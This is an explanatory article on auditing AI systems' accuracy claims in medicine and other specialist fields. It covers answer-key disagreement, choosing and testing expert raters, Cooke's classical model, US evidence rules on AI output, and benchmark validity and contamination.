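# Who is qualified to audit the accuracy of AI systems in medicine, law, history and science

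## What an accuracy audit is and who takes part

Companies that sell AI systems often publish a figure for how many of the systems' answers to medical, legal, historical and scientific questions are right. In an accuracy audit, people who had no part in producing that figure check it under rules they set before seeing any results. The term comes from financial auditing, in which an outside accountant examines a company's books. The accountant mainly needs to know accounting, but someone who audits an AI system's answers about medicines needs to know both pharmacology and how to test an AI system, and few people know both.

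### What has to be settled first

Suppose a company advertises that its assistant answers drug-interaction questions correctly 95% of the time. Two drugs interact when one changes the effect of the other, as when a painkiller makes bleeding more likely in a patient on a blood thinner. Before auditors can check the figure, they have to settle which questions it covers, which version of the assistant was tested, which answer key to use, what counts as an error, who marks the answers, and how to combine several people's marks into one number.

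The choice of questions alone can determine whether an accuracy claim holds up. In 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing on general-purpose text found 53% accuracy. Workado had told customers that it built the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the agency alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing. Chatbots' accuracy on drug questions also varies by topic. In a Thai study, *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, ChatGPT answered every question correctly on general product information and adverse effects, while all three chatbots did poorly on medicines for children, herbal supplements and pharmacy law. The study had only four questions per category, too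 few to rank the chatbots, but a company that left out the questions on children's medicines could have advertised a higher score.

The version matters because the model behind a product may change while the product's name stays the same. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a 2026 study of advice to parents on vitamin D, makes this point about its own results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

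An auditor also needs an answer key, and the commercial databases that pharmacists use to look up drug interactions often disagree. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) ran 130 real prescriptions through Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com, which together flagged 1,143 pairs of drugs. About 70% of the pairs appeared in only one database and 9% in all three. Of the 107 pairs that all three listed, Micromedex rated 65 as major, but all three agreed on that rating for only 10. The blood thinner apixaban with the painkiller diclofenac is a major interaction in Micromedex, moderate in Drugs.com and minor in Lexicomp, so an auditor would mark an AI assistant's answer of "moderate" correct only if the answer key were Drugs.com.

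Interaction checkers also disagree about drugs other than blood thinners. For six common antidepressants, Xu, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers* that all five checkers agreed on only 12% to 20% of the drugs that at least one of them listed as interacting. Answer keys also change over time, so an auditor has to record the date of the key as well as the date of the assistant. *Potentially Clinically Relevant Drug–Drug Interactions in Oncology Patients Receiving Chronic Opioid Therapy*, a 2026 study that used Lexicomp and Medscape, gives the exact days of its searches in July because both databases change continuously and have no version numbers.

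What counts as an error is partly a matter of definition. The assistant can miss a real interaction, warn of one that does not exist, get the severity wrong, or get the severity right and recommend the wrong action. A company that counts only missed interactions will report a lower error rate than one that counts all of these. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas firm whose software summarizes hospital patients' conditions, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, a hallucination being an incorrect or misleading output. The Texas attorney general alleged that such claims were inaccurate. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), the settlement requires Pieces, for five years, either to accompany any such figure with its definition and method of calculation or to hire an independent third-party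 auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces can therefore rely on an auditor's findings instead of explaining its figure, which makes the choice of auditor important.

The last two matters, who marks the answers and how their marks are combined, can change the result even when the answers stay the same. Suppose three pharmacists each mark the same 100 answers and each finds five wrong, but no two of them object to the same answer. Each pharmacist alone would give the assistant 95%. Combining their marks gives 100% if an answer fails only when a majority rejects it, but 85% if one objection is enough.

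Medicine has a checklist that covers most of these decisions. In *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, the CHART Collaborative (2025) asks researchers to report the model's name and version, the prompts, the date and place of each query, the reference standard, the number and characteristics of the people who judged the answers, whether those people knew which chatbot they were judging, and how the researchers chose the sample size. Of 137 earlier studies, fewer than 40% gave key details such as the date of the queries or the number of prompts. CHART covers only reporting, so a study can report every item and still use a poor reference standard. Studies must also describe their evaluators, but CHART sets no minimum for what those evaluators should know.

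### What there is to check besides correctness

*Epistemic reliability* is how far people can depend on a system's statements. It includes whether the statements are correct and properly sourced, and whether the system's expressed confidence matches how often it turns out to be right. A reliable system also declines to answer when it has too little information. The percentage of correct answers measures only part of this, and auditing the different parts requires different kinds of knowledge.

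A domain expert, in this example a pharmacist or physician, judges whether the answer is correct. Only part of checking its sources requires an expert. Anyone with a library login can find out whether a cited article exists, but only someone who reads such articles for a living can judge whether it supports the claim and whether a careful professional would rely on it. In the Thai study, Copilot's references ranged from Mahidol University's pharmacy faculty and Britain's NHS to Pantip, a Thai web forum, while ChatGPT and Gemini gave no references.

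*Calibration* is the match between a system's confidence and how often it is right, and it can only be measured over many answers. An auditor collects all the answers that the system gave with, say, 90% confidence and counts how many were right. If the system is well calibrated, about nine in ten were. Domain experts must mark the answers before a statistician can do this calculation.

Assessing an AI system's refusals to answer requires both subject knowledge and knowledge of measurement. A pharmacist can judge whether a question could be answered as asked, for instance without knowing the patient's kidney function, but a measurement specialist has to decide how to score a refusal. If an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 76 right, it is correct on 95% of the questions it answered but only 76% of all the questions, and a marketing department would have reason to publish the higher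 figure.

### Benchmarks, evaluations and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule. Evaluation is a broader term, which Brundage and colleagues use for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. They define an audit as a systematic process in which "a qualified party" examines evidence to assure others that stated information is accurate or that standards are being met. *Audit Cards* (2025) describes an evaluation as the test that auditors run as part of an audit, and a benchmark as one possible design for that test.

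Running the drug assistant on 500 stored drug pairs is a benchmark test. A fuller evaluation adds a sample of real enquiries from hospital wards and an analysis of where the answers go wrong. In an audit, the auditor starts with the company's claim of 95% accuracy, checks whether the measurements support it, and signs the verdict.

Researchers often use the term more loosely than this. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) notes that some use "audit" for reviews of the whole development process and others only for tests of the technology. It uses "assurance" to cover both, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes independence in its definition of an audit but, following common practice, also describes internal audits. A buyer who sees "audited" in a brochure therefore learns little without knowing who did the audit.

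Internal auditors work for the company that made the claim. They can see everything and fix problems early, but, as Verma and colleagues observe, outsiders do not find them credible, and companies seldom publish their findings. A commissioned auditor is an outsider the company hires. Brundage and colleagues point out that this work is usually done under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, the scope and what is published. An independent auditor, such as a university group, a regulator or a charity, has no obligations to the company, but the company often gives it no access.

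Brundage and colleagues are mainly concerned with audits of a company's security practices, where lack of access is a serious handicap. It matters less for accuracy audits, because an outsider can buy the drug assistant, ask it questions and mark the answers. The outsider cannot see which model was running that day. An independent accuracy audit is therefore quite practical, as long as somebody pays for it on terms that leave the auditors free to publish.

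### The people an audit needs

*Domain experts* are people trained and practising in the field the answers are about. They write or vet the questions, check the answer key and mark the answers. Whoever designs the audit chooses how much training these experts should have. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study at Hannover Medical School, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each compared chatbot and physician answers to 70 real queries from health professionals, without knowing which was which. All three found factual errors more often in the chatbot's answers. The chatbot was the free 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the result is out of date, but the design is still worth copying because it shows whether the verdict depends on the marker's seniority.

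The *evaluation specialist* knows how to test AI systems, which includes wording and sending the questions, recording the replies, and making sure a change in the software isn't mistaken for a change in accuracy. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) gives a reason to have one. It examines audits that slightly alter a benchmark's questions to see whether the benchmark measures what its makers intended, and it argues that details of the auditors' own software can produce the conclusion without any sign of this in the reported numbers. Li, Fan and Zhuang audited their own work on two models and five safety benchmarks and demonstrated five classes of such failure. After they applied a six-point check, none of their results counted as confirmed. A pharmacist reading the final percentages could not have noticed anything wrong. The case study is small, and the paper calls its list of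 failures illustrative.

The *statistician* works out how many answers the auditors must mark and what conclusions the result can support. By a standard rule of thumb, if auditors check *n* independent cases and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Pieces claimed fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries. To support that claim, auditors would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, which would take 10,000 hours of a clinician's time at two minutes per summary.

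A *chair* makes sure the audit follows its rules, decides what happens when the experts disagree, and is responsible for the verdict. In a small audit, one person may fill two of these roles. The CHART panel, by contrast, had 48 members, including clinicians, statisticians, AI researchers, journal editors and patients. It set up one subgroup to revise the AI terminology and another to review the items on statistics.

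Published audits seldom define their roles so clearly. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and reviewed the 58 that dealt with system integration audits, which examine how an AI system works with other components, other systems and its users. About a third concerned healthcare, the largest single area. Over half of the documents named no explicit auditor role, and most of those that did gave no indication of the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. Domain experts took part in 44.8% of the audits and the system's own developers in 46.6%. Nearly three-quarters of the audits took an internal approach, and most of the people involved were neither external nor independent. Davis and colleagues conclude that these audits look more like evaluations.

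About two-thirds of the documents described joint audits, in which several roles share the work. One team of radiologists in the review held that the work needs both a radiologist and a data scientist, who must spend hours together reading every case the AI got wrong. But Davis and colleagues found that sharing the work left it unclear who led the audit and who was responsible for the outcome, a problem that appointing a chair solves.

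These figures describe system integration audits, which are related to accuracy audits but different from them, although technical performance was the quality they assessed most often. The searches date from November 2024, and about two-thirds of the documents propose or sketch an audit without applying an existing method. The review is therefore better evidence of what researchers think to specify than of what working auditors do. Its findings on what researchers specify are still fairly damning, because a proposal should say who the auditor ought to be.

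Davis and colleagues draw a comparison with aviation, where the US certification system requires third-party auditors to complete a set course of training. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI, an accreditation scheme with endorsements for particular specialties. Without such a scheme, whoever commissions an audit usually cannot judge the expertise being hired and has to go by outward signs of it. Philosophers have studied this problem as the layperson's choice between experts. A software company that hires pharmacists because it has none can confirm a licence, count publications and telephone a former employer, but it cannot tell whether a pharmacist has marked the apixaban question correctly. The pharmacist is no better placed to judge the statistician. Even the CHART Collaborative, when choosing its own panel, defined experts as people who had made important academic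 contributions to their discipline, which is a measure of standing among colleagues.

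## How to tell whether someone can judge answers in a specialist field

The software company that needs pharmacists can look at a candidate's title, licence, specialty, recent practice, reputation among other pharmacists, and performance on a test. These are listed roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest. They also go from the cheapest to check to the most expensive, which may be why many projects check only the title.

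### From titles to tests

Researchers often call someone an expert without saying why. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers about building machine-learning systems, which are programs that learn from examples. They searched for papers with terms such as "domain expert" in the title, so expertise was a theme of the work they reviewed. Even so, 51 of the papers gave no explicit criteria for the experts or non-experts they used, and for 29 of those Díaz and Smith could not infer any from the rest of the study. In one paper where they could infer criteria, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. The most common bases they could identify were a job (31 papers), a degree or certificate (30) and time spent working in the field (20).

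A licence shows that a regulator once found the holder fit to practise, but it covers a whole profession. A pharmacist who has run a high-street shop for twenty years may hold the same licence as one who manages blood thinners on a hospital ward. A specialty is narrower. OpenAI used HealthBench, its benchmark of health conversations, to test whether it matters that physicians mark answers in their own specialty. A specialist certificate may be years old, so the company should also ask when the candidate last dealt with questions like those in the audit.

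A pharmacist's reputation among colleagues may be a poor guide to how accurately they answer questions, even though colleagues can judge the substance of their work. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman and colleagues, 2011) describes a study in which experts predicted how they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts largely agreed on who was good, but their rankings were a poor guide to how well people answered. In three of the workshops, peer ratings had a correlation of about 0.5 with years of experience (1 would be a perfect match) and of 0.68 to 0.85 with people's ratings of themselves. Qualifications had almost no correlation with peer ratings in two workshops, because every participant had a relevant postgraduate degree. Similarly, a licence cannot help a company choose between pharmacists on a shortlist if all of them are licensed.

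*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of questions about the Great Barrier Reef, also suggests that status is of little use for choosing among people who already know the subject. Among its 76 participants, accuracy and calibration did not clearly differ between professors or doctors and the rest, between age groups, or between people who had and had not given expert advice on the reef before. The 54 who had published at least one technical report or peer-reviewed paper were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 who had not. Most participants came through professional networks, conferences and recommendations, so the result does not show that people new to the subject would have done as well.

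Another approach combines the signals into one number. In *What is an expert?* (2013), Caley, O'Leary and colleagues did this for taxonomists, the biologists who classify species. They consulted taxonomists to work out the structure of a Bayesian network, a model that links contributing factors through probabilities. The resulting number therefore reflects what the profession believes makes a good taxonomist, and someone would still have to compare it with how many specimens each person identifies correctly.

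The company's remaining option is to test candidates by giving them a set of answers, some of them wrong in known ways, and counting how many of the errors they catch. Journal editors have tested peer reviewers this way by planting mistakes in manuscripts. But a company with no pharmacists would need help to write or mark such a test in pharmacy.

### What a layperson can go on

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether someone can have good reasons to trust one expert over another while remaining a layperson. He traces the question back to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman is more hopeful than the philosopher John Hardwig, who had argued that laypeople's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including their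 credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Suppose two pharmacists, Ruiz and Chen, apply to the software company. Ruiz rates the interaction between apixaban and diclofenac as major, and Chen rates it as moderate.

The company can read both pharmacists' arguments, but it cannot check the pharmacology. If Ruiz answers every objection and Chen leaves several unanswered, Goldman would count that as inconclusive evidence that Ruiz knows more. He warns against giving much weight to quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. Choosing auditors by video call is therefore likely to favor fluent speakers.

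The company might then ask other pharmacists and go with the majority. Goldman shows that this helps only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Write H for "the interaction is major", and X and Y for two pharmacists saying so. The strength of their joint evidence is a ratio of probabilities, which splits into two factors:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

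Suppose each pharmacist calls 90% of major interactions major, but also 30% of the lesser ones. If Ruiz alone calls an interaction major, the ratio is 3, so a company that began at even odds should now put the probability that it is major at 75%. If a colleague independently agrees, the ratio becomes 9 and the probability rises to 90%. If the colleague just repeats whatever Ruiz says, the agreement multiplies the ratio by 1 and the probability stays at 75%, however many such colleagues the company consults. The same is true if the colleague sometimes disagrees with Ruiz but is no more likely to agree when Ruiz is right than when Ruiz is wrong.

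This is a danger with drug interactions. Ruiz may simply have looked up the pair of drugs in Micromedex, and Chen in Drugs.com. Five more pharmacists who used Micromedex would all agree with Ruiz without adding independent evidence.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. Examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the examiners consider fundamental. A licence is therefore only as reliable as the profession that grants it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found the real expertise of mental health professionals very much in doubt despite their credentials.

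Conflicts of interest are easier for outsiders to check. The company can ask whether Chen has ever worked for the assistant's maker. Goldman cites evidence that such ties matter. In a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, 5% of those sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits. But a layperson will struggle to see a bias shared by a whole field, and a candidate with no conflicts may still be bad at pharmacology.

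Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence. He argues that people who can't judge an expert's answers when they are given can still find out whether some of them were right, because some answers become checkable later. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a car owner who knows nothing about engines can see whether a mechanic's repair worked. Once laypeople have verified a few experts this way, they can reasonably extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

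The company can rarely check severity ratings this way, because most patients who take apixaban with diclofenac may have no serious bleeding, while some who take apixaban alone will bleed. Nobody has checked which of Chen's past ratings were right. Even where outcomes are known, the company needs a pharmacist to tell which ones reflect skill and which reflect luck or an easy case. But it can pay for that help once, to assemble questions with settled answers, and then use those questions to test every candidate.

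### Doing the work and talking about it

Such a test should cover more than facts. Goldman defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do a field's work, such as managing a patient's blood thinners or running a chemical reaction. *Interactional expertise* is the ability to discuss that work competently without being able to do it. People acquire it by spending a long time among practitioners, as some science journalists do.

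The sociologist Harry Collins acquired interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field fluently without practising it, by studying gravitational-wave physicists for many years. In an experiment reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same questions about the field, and nine gravitational-wave researchers tried to tell from the answers which one was the physicist. Seven could not decide, and the other two picked Collins.

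People like Collins can help with an audit because they can often tell whether an answer states the accepted view and whether a cited paper supports it. Goldman also allows for a weak sense of "expert" that covers someone who knows the evidence and the leading opinions in a field, even if that person's own conclusions are largely wrong. But contributory experts should mark answers that describe a procedure, because such an answer can sound right and still fail in practice. A chemist who has run the reaction, for example, is more likely to notice that the mixture would overheat. The company should also have candidates work through cases instead of interviewing them. Candidates talk about the work in an interview, and someone with only interactional expertise can do that well, as the physicists' failure to spot Collins shows.

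Marking answers is also a separate skill from knowing the field. *Expertise in performance assessment* explored what makes someone good at assessing other people's performance, such as a medical student running a busy clinic. Its model combines knowledge of the field, long practical experience of assessing, and feedback from credible sources. The evidence comes from assessors' own accounts and does not measure their accuracy. The point about feedback is still worth taking seriously, because a clinician can treat patients for a whole career without hearing whether they mark answers too harshly.

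### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to weight experts by their test results. He described the method, called the classical model, in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Analysts use it when several experts give different estimates of a number that nobody can measure directly, such as the chance of a volcanic eruption.

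The organisers first ask the experts questions from their own field to which the organisers know the answers and the experts do not. They might ask pharmacists, for example, what percentage of the apixaban patients in an unpublished hospital survey were also taking a painkiller like diclofenac. Each expert answers with three figures, called the 5%, 50% and 95% *quantiles*. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 95% chance of falling below the third.

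The three figures divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are right, 5% of true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest. Over 20 questions that makes 1, 9, 9 and 1. Suppose Ruiz and Chen both take the test:

| Where the true value fell | Expected | Ruiz | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% figure | 1 | 1 | 5 |
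| Between the 5% and 50% figures | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Between the 50% and 95% figures | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Above the 95% figure | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **Calibration score** | | **0.97** | **0.00001** |

To calculate the score, the organisers first measure how far the observed shares *s* are from the expected shares *p* by adding up *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals. Ruiz's observed and expected shares are equal in the outer two intervals, so those contribute nothing. The middle two give 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), which is about 0.0056. Chen's four intervals add up to about 0.631. The organisers then multiply each sum by 40, which is twice the number of questions, to get 0.22 for Ruiz and 25.2 for Chen.

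If an expert's probabilities are right, this last figure approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability, under this distribution, of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. A well-calibrated expert would do as badly as Ruiz or worse 97% of the time, but as badly as Chen or worse only about once in 70,000 tests. Chen was overconfident, giving ranges that missed 11 of the 20 true values when they should have missed about two.

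Experts can also give ranges that are too wide. Someone whose ranges catch all 20 true values, with ten on each side of the 50% figure, still scores 0.24 for calibration, so calibration alone would let an expert get by with vague answers. The model therefore includes a second score, for informativeness, which compares the expert's figures with an even spread over the whole plausible range. If the answer could be anything from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 5, 50 and 95 matches the even spread and scores 0, while one who gives 20, 30 and 40 scores about 1.16. The organisers average this score over all the questions.

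An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their informativeness score, or zero if their calibration is below a cut-off, commonly 0.05. If Ruiz averages 1.16 for informativeness, Ruiz's weight is about 1.13. Even if Chen were twice as informative as Ruiz, Chen's weight would be only 0.00003, which the cut-off would reduce to zero. The organisers then rescale the weights to add up to one and use them to average the experts' probabilities on the questions that nobody can answer yet.

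Critics note that the calibration score depends only on which interval the true value falls in, so a narrow miss lowers the score as much as an error by a factor of ten. They add that the cut-off can give one or two people all the weight, and that someone who is good at estimating how common a prescription is may be poor at judging how dangerous it is. Defenders of the method reply that the weights measure performance on one set of questions, not scholarship, and that organisers can choose test questions close to the real ones.

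The most damaging criticism was that early comparisons tended to test the performance weights on the same questions used to calculate them, which makes the method look better than it is. The decision analyst Robert Clemen left questions out, calculated the weights from the rest, and tested them on the omitted ones. In his 2008 comment on the model, he reported that they did not reliably beat equal weights. Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time biases the test against performance weights, because dropping a question shifts weight towards the experts who did worst on it. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) instead left out more than one question at a time in 33 studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights in most of them. On balance this favours testing experts, but the advantage over equal weights isn't large or consistent enough for a small audit to need Cooke's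 exact formula.

An accuracy audit would have to adapt the method, since its raters mostly decide whether answers are right or wrong and seldom estimate quantities. The company could give each candidate 100 answers whose status a few trusted pharmacists have already settled, ask for a verdict and a level of confidence on each, and compare the candidate's confidence with how often they were right. This would catch candidates who don't know their field or are too sure of themselves. But the test could not include unsettled questions, such as how to rate apixaban with diclofenac, on which the databases disagree, so it could not show who is best at judging them.

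### How American courts decide

The judge who decides whether a jury may hear an expert witness is usually a layperson in the witness's field. From 1923 to 1993 federal judges used the test in *Frye v. United States*, which required the principle behind the testimony to be generally accepted in its field. In Goldman's terms, they were relying on agreement from other experts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) the Supreme Court replaced this test with a more flexible list of factors, none of which is decisive by itself. Judges still consider general acceptance, but they also consider whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is, and whether it has been peer reviewed and published.

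Federal Rule of Evidence 702 treats the witness and the method separately. A person can qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, which is a low bar. The side calling the witness must then show that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, and applies reliable principles and methods reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment spelled out that the judge must find each of these more likely than not. According to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, many courts had been using the requirements to decide how much weight testimony deserved, when they are conditions for admitting it. An eminent cardiologist can therefore qualify as an expert and still be barred from testifying. Someone reading an accuracy audit can likewise ask separately who marked the answers and whether their method was sound.

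Rule 702 also applies to an expert who relies on an AI system. It does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert, for instance through a technician who only ran the system. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) says that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying Rule 702's four requirements to the output itself.

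The proposal was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Furman, who chairs the advisory committee, reports that most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A few thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, among others, said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Commentators also disagreed about whether courts should ever admit AI output without an expert to vouch for it. The committee's redraft ordinarily requires an expert, but lets the judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note gives examples of such proof, including convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. It also says judges should consider whether anyone independent of the developer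 has evaluated the system, and whether it was validated in circumstances similar to the case. If the redraft became law, a good accuracy audit would be useful evidence in court, but an audit that used the wrong kind of questions would count for much less.

The advisory committee declined to advance the redraft in May 2026, and Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* records that the Standing Committee, the body above it, sent the proposal back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. The advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether courts need the rule, and by early November Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

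Jeffrey Bellin, a Vanderbilt law professor, would rather extend the hearsay rule to cover what an AI system told a witness. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Furman's committee had considered it a poor fit because the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and a lawyer cannot cross-examine an AI process. Bellin replies that the rule already has a developed set of exceptions for deciding which out-of-court statements a jury may hear, and that these would suit AI output surprisingly well.

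## What specialists in machine learning and measurement contribute

A pharmacist who can spot every wrong answer may still misjudge an AI system's accuracy, for example by testing it on exam questions that its developer used in training. A machine-learning specialist would think to check for that, but might accept an answer key that a pharmacist would reject.

### High scores and disappointing tools

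For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in 2019 watching managers in a large US hospital's radiology department decide whether to adopt five AI tools. The managers were radiologists, and most of them still read scans every day or week. The hospital relied on technical scores, which the developers had produced by comparing each tool's output with an answer key.

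| Tool | Developers' score | Source of the answer key | What troubled the radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines brain tumours | 0.79 to 0.91 for three tumour regions | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | Clean research images, unlike everyday scans |
| Estimates the age of a child's bones | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Hospital staff had trained on several different standards |
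| Finds cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies within 120 days | Human readers had no earlier images to compare |
| Sorts chest X-rays by urgency | 0.85 to 0.97 for 14 diseases | Four radiologists with 4 to 28 years' experience | An enlarged heart counted as abnormal |
| Classifies breast lumps on ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis a year later | Two cropped images and little else to go on |

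Most of these scores are AUCs (areas under the curve). For a tool that looks for cancer, the AUC is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect tool gets 1. The brain tumour scores instead measure how much the tool's outline of the tumour overlaps with an expert's.

The hospital then tested the tools on its own scans, mostly treating its radiologists' readings as the correct answers. None of the five met expectations. The brain tool's outlines included part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

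The managers came to think that the developers' data left out much of what radiologists do to reach a diagnosis. Radiologists compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and the profession regards failing to do so as malpractice. But the readers in the mammogram study saw only the current image, because the developers wanted the tool and the humans to work from the same information. Lebovitz and colleagues call a recorded diagnosis, such as "malignant", "know-what", and the practices that produce it, such as comparing images from different years or talking the case over with a colleague, "know-how". A high AUC is no evidence that a tool can do without these practices.

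A machine-learning specialist could have calculated every AUC correctly without noticing these gaps. The radiologists missed them too at first, because they started with the scores and the credentials of the people who had labelled the data. They found the gaps only after the trials went badly, when they compared the tools' way of reaching a diagnosis with their own. Auditors could make that comparison before looking at any scores.

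The study is weaker evidence of how inaccurate the tools were. The hospital's own answer keys usually rested on the opinions of one or two radiologists, so some of the apparent errors may have been the radiologists'. One manager admitted, "I have no idea how good we are." The department continued with three of the tools because it thought its existing methods for brain tumours and bone age left plenty of room for improvement, and because the chest tool would only change the order in which radiologists read the X-rays. An inaccurate tool can still be useful, but its developer should not then market it as accurate.

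### Whether a test measures the right thing

Measurement specialists use the term *construct validity* for how well a score supports the claim based on it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks for language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, from papers at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently read 46 of the papers agreed only moderately.

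The company with the drug assistant could run into the same trouble by testing it on 500 questions from a pharmacists' licensing exam. An exam question contains the facts needed to answer it, but a nurse on a ward may not mention that the patient has kidney disease. A pharmacist would know that such omissions are common. A measurement specialist would test whether systems that do well on the exam also do well on real enquiries from wards. If they don't, the exam score is weak evidence for a claim about hospital use, even if the answer key is perfect.

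### Choosing the questions and the settings

Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model may reproduce them and score higher than it would on new questions. This is called *data leakage* or contamination. A pharmacist marking the answers wouldn't notice it, because the answers would be correct. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources, both of which make leakage more likely.

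The usual defence against leakage is to keep the questions private. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models independently of their developers, now bases 60% of its main index on tests with private questions or answers. When it launched its factual benchmark AA-Omniscience, it published only 10% of the 6,000 questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) chose these so that models scored about the same on them as on the full set. If a later model did much better on the public questions than on equally difficult private ones, leakage would be a likely explanation.

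If the answer key is secret, outsiders cannot check it for mistakes. Private questions also do not stay entirely private, because an auditor who tests a commercial system has to send them to the company's servers. The safest course is to write new questions for each audit, but this takes more of the domain experts' time.

New questions may still not represent the ones a system will face in use. At least 27% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review relied wholly or partly on *convenience sampling*, using whatever material was easy to get, and only 17.1% used random sampling. One example they give is AIME, a mathematics competition that contestants sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers. For the drug assistant, the auditors could draw questions at random from a hospital's record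 of enquiries. They could also draw separately from each type of enquiry, so that rarer ones, such as those about children's medicines, are sure to appear.

The auditors must also choose the system's settings. Many AI models let users select how much the model reasons before it answers, and more reasoning doesn't always give a better score. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at its "high" setting but 28.0% at the more demanding "xhigh" setting. Some of that difference may be chance. Scores also depend on the tools a model can use. AA-Omniscience tests what models can recall without searching the web, so its results may not apply to a drug assistant that looks up every answer in a database. An audit of a product should use the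 settings and tools that customers get, but a pharmacist using the assistant through an ordinary web page may not be able to tell what those are.

### Asking the same question again

An unchanged language model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark on how land has changed in satellite images, includes 226 questions that each model answered three times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna got 40% right on an average run. It was right at least once on 63% of the questions and all three times on only 19%. A company could call any of these figures the model's accuracy. For Claude Opus 5.5, which got more questions right all three times than any other model, the same figures were 89%, 91% and 85%.

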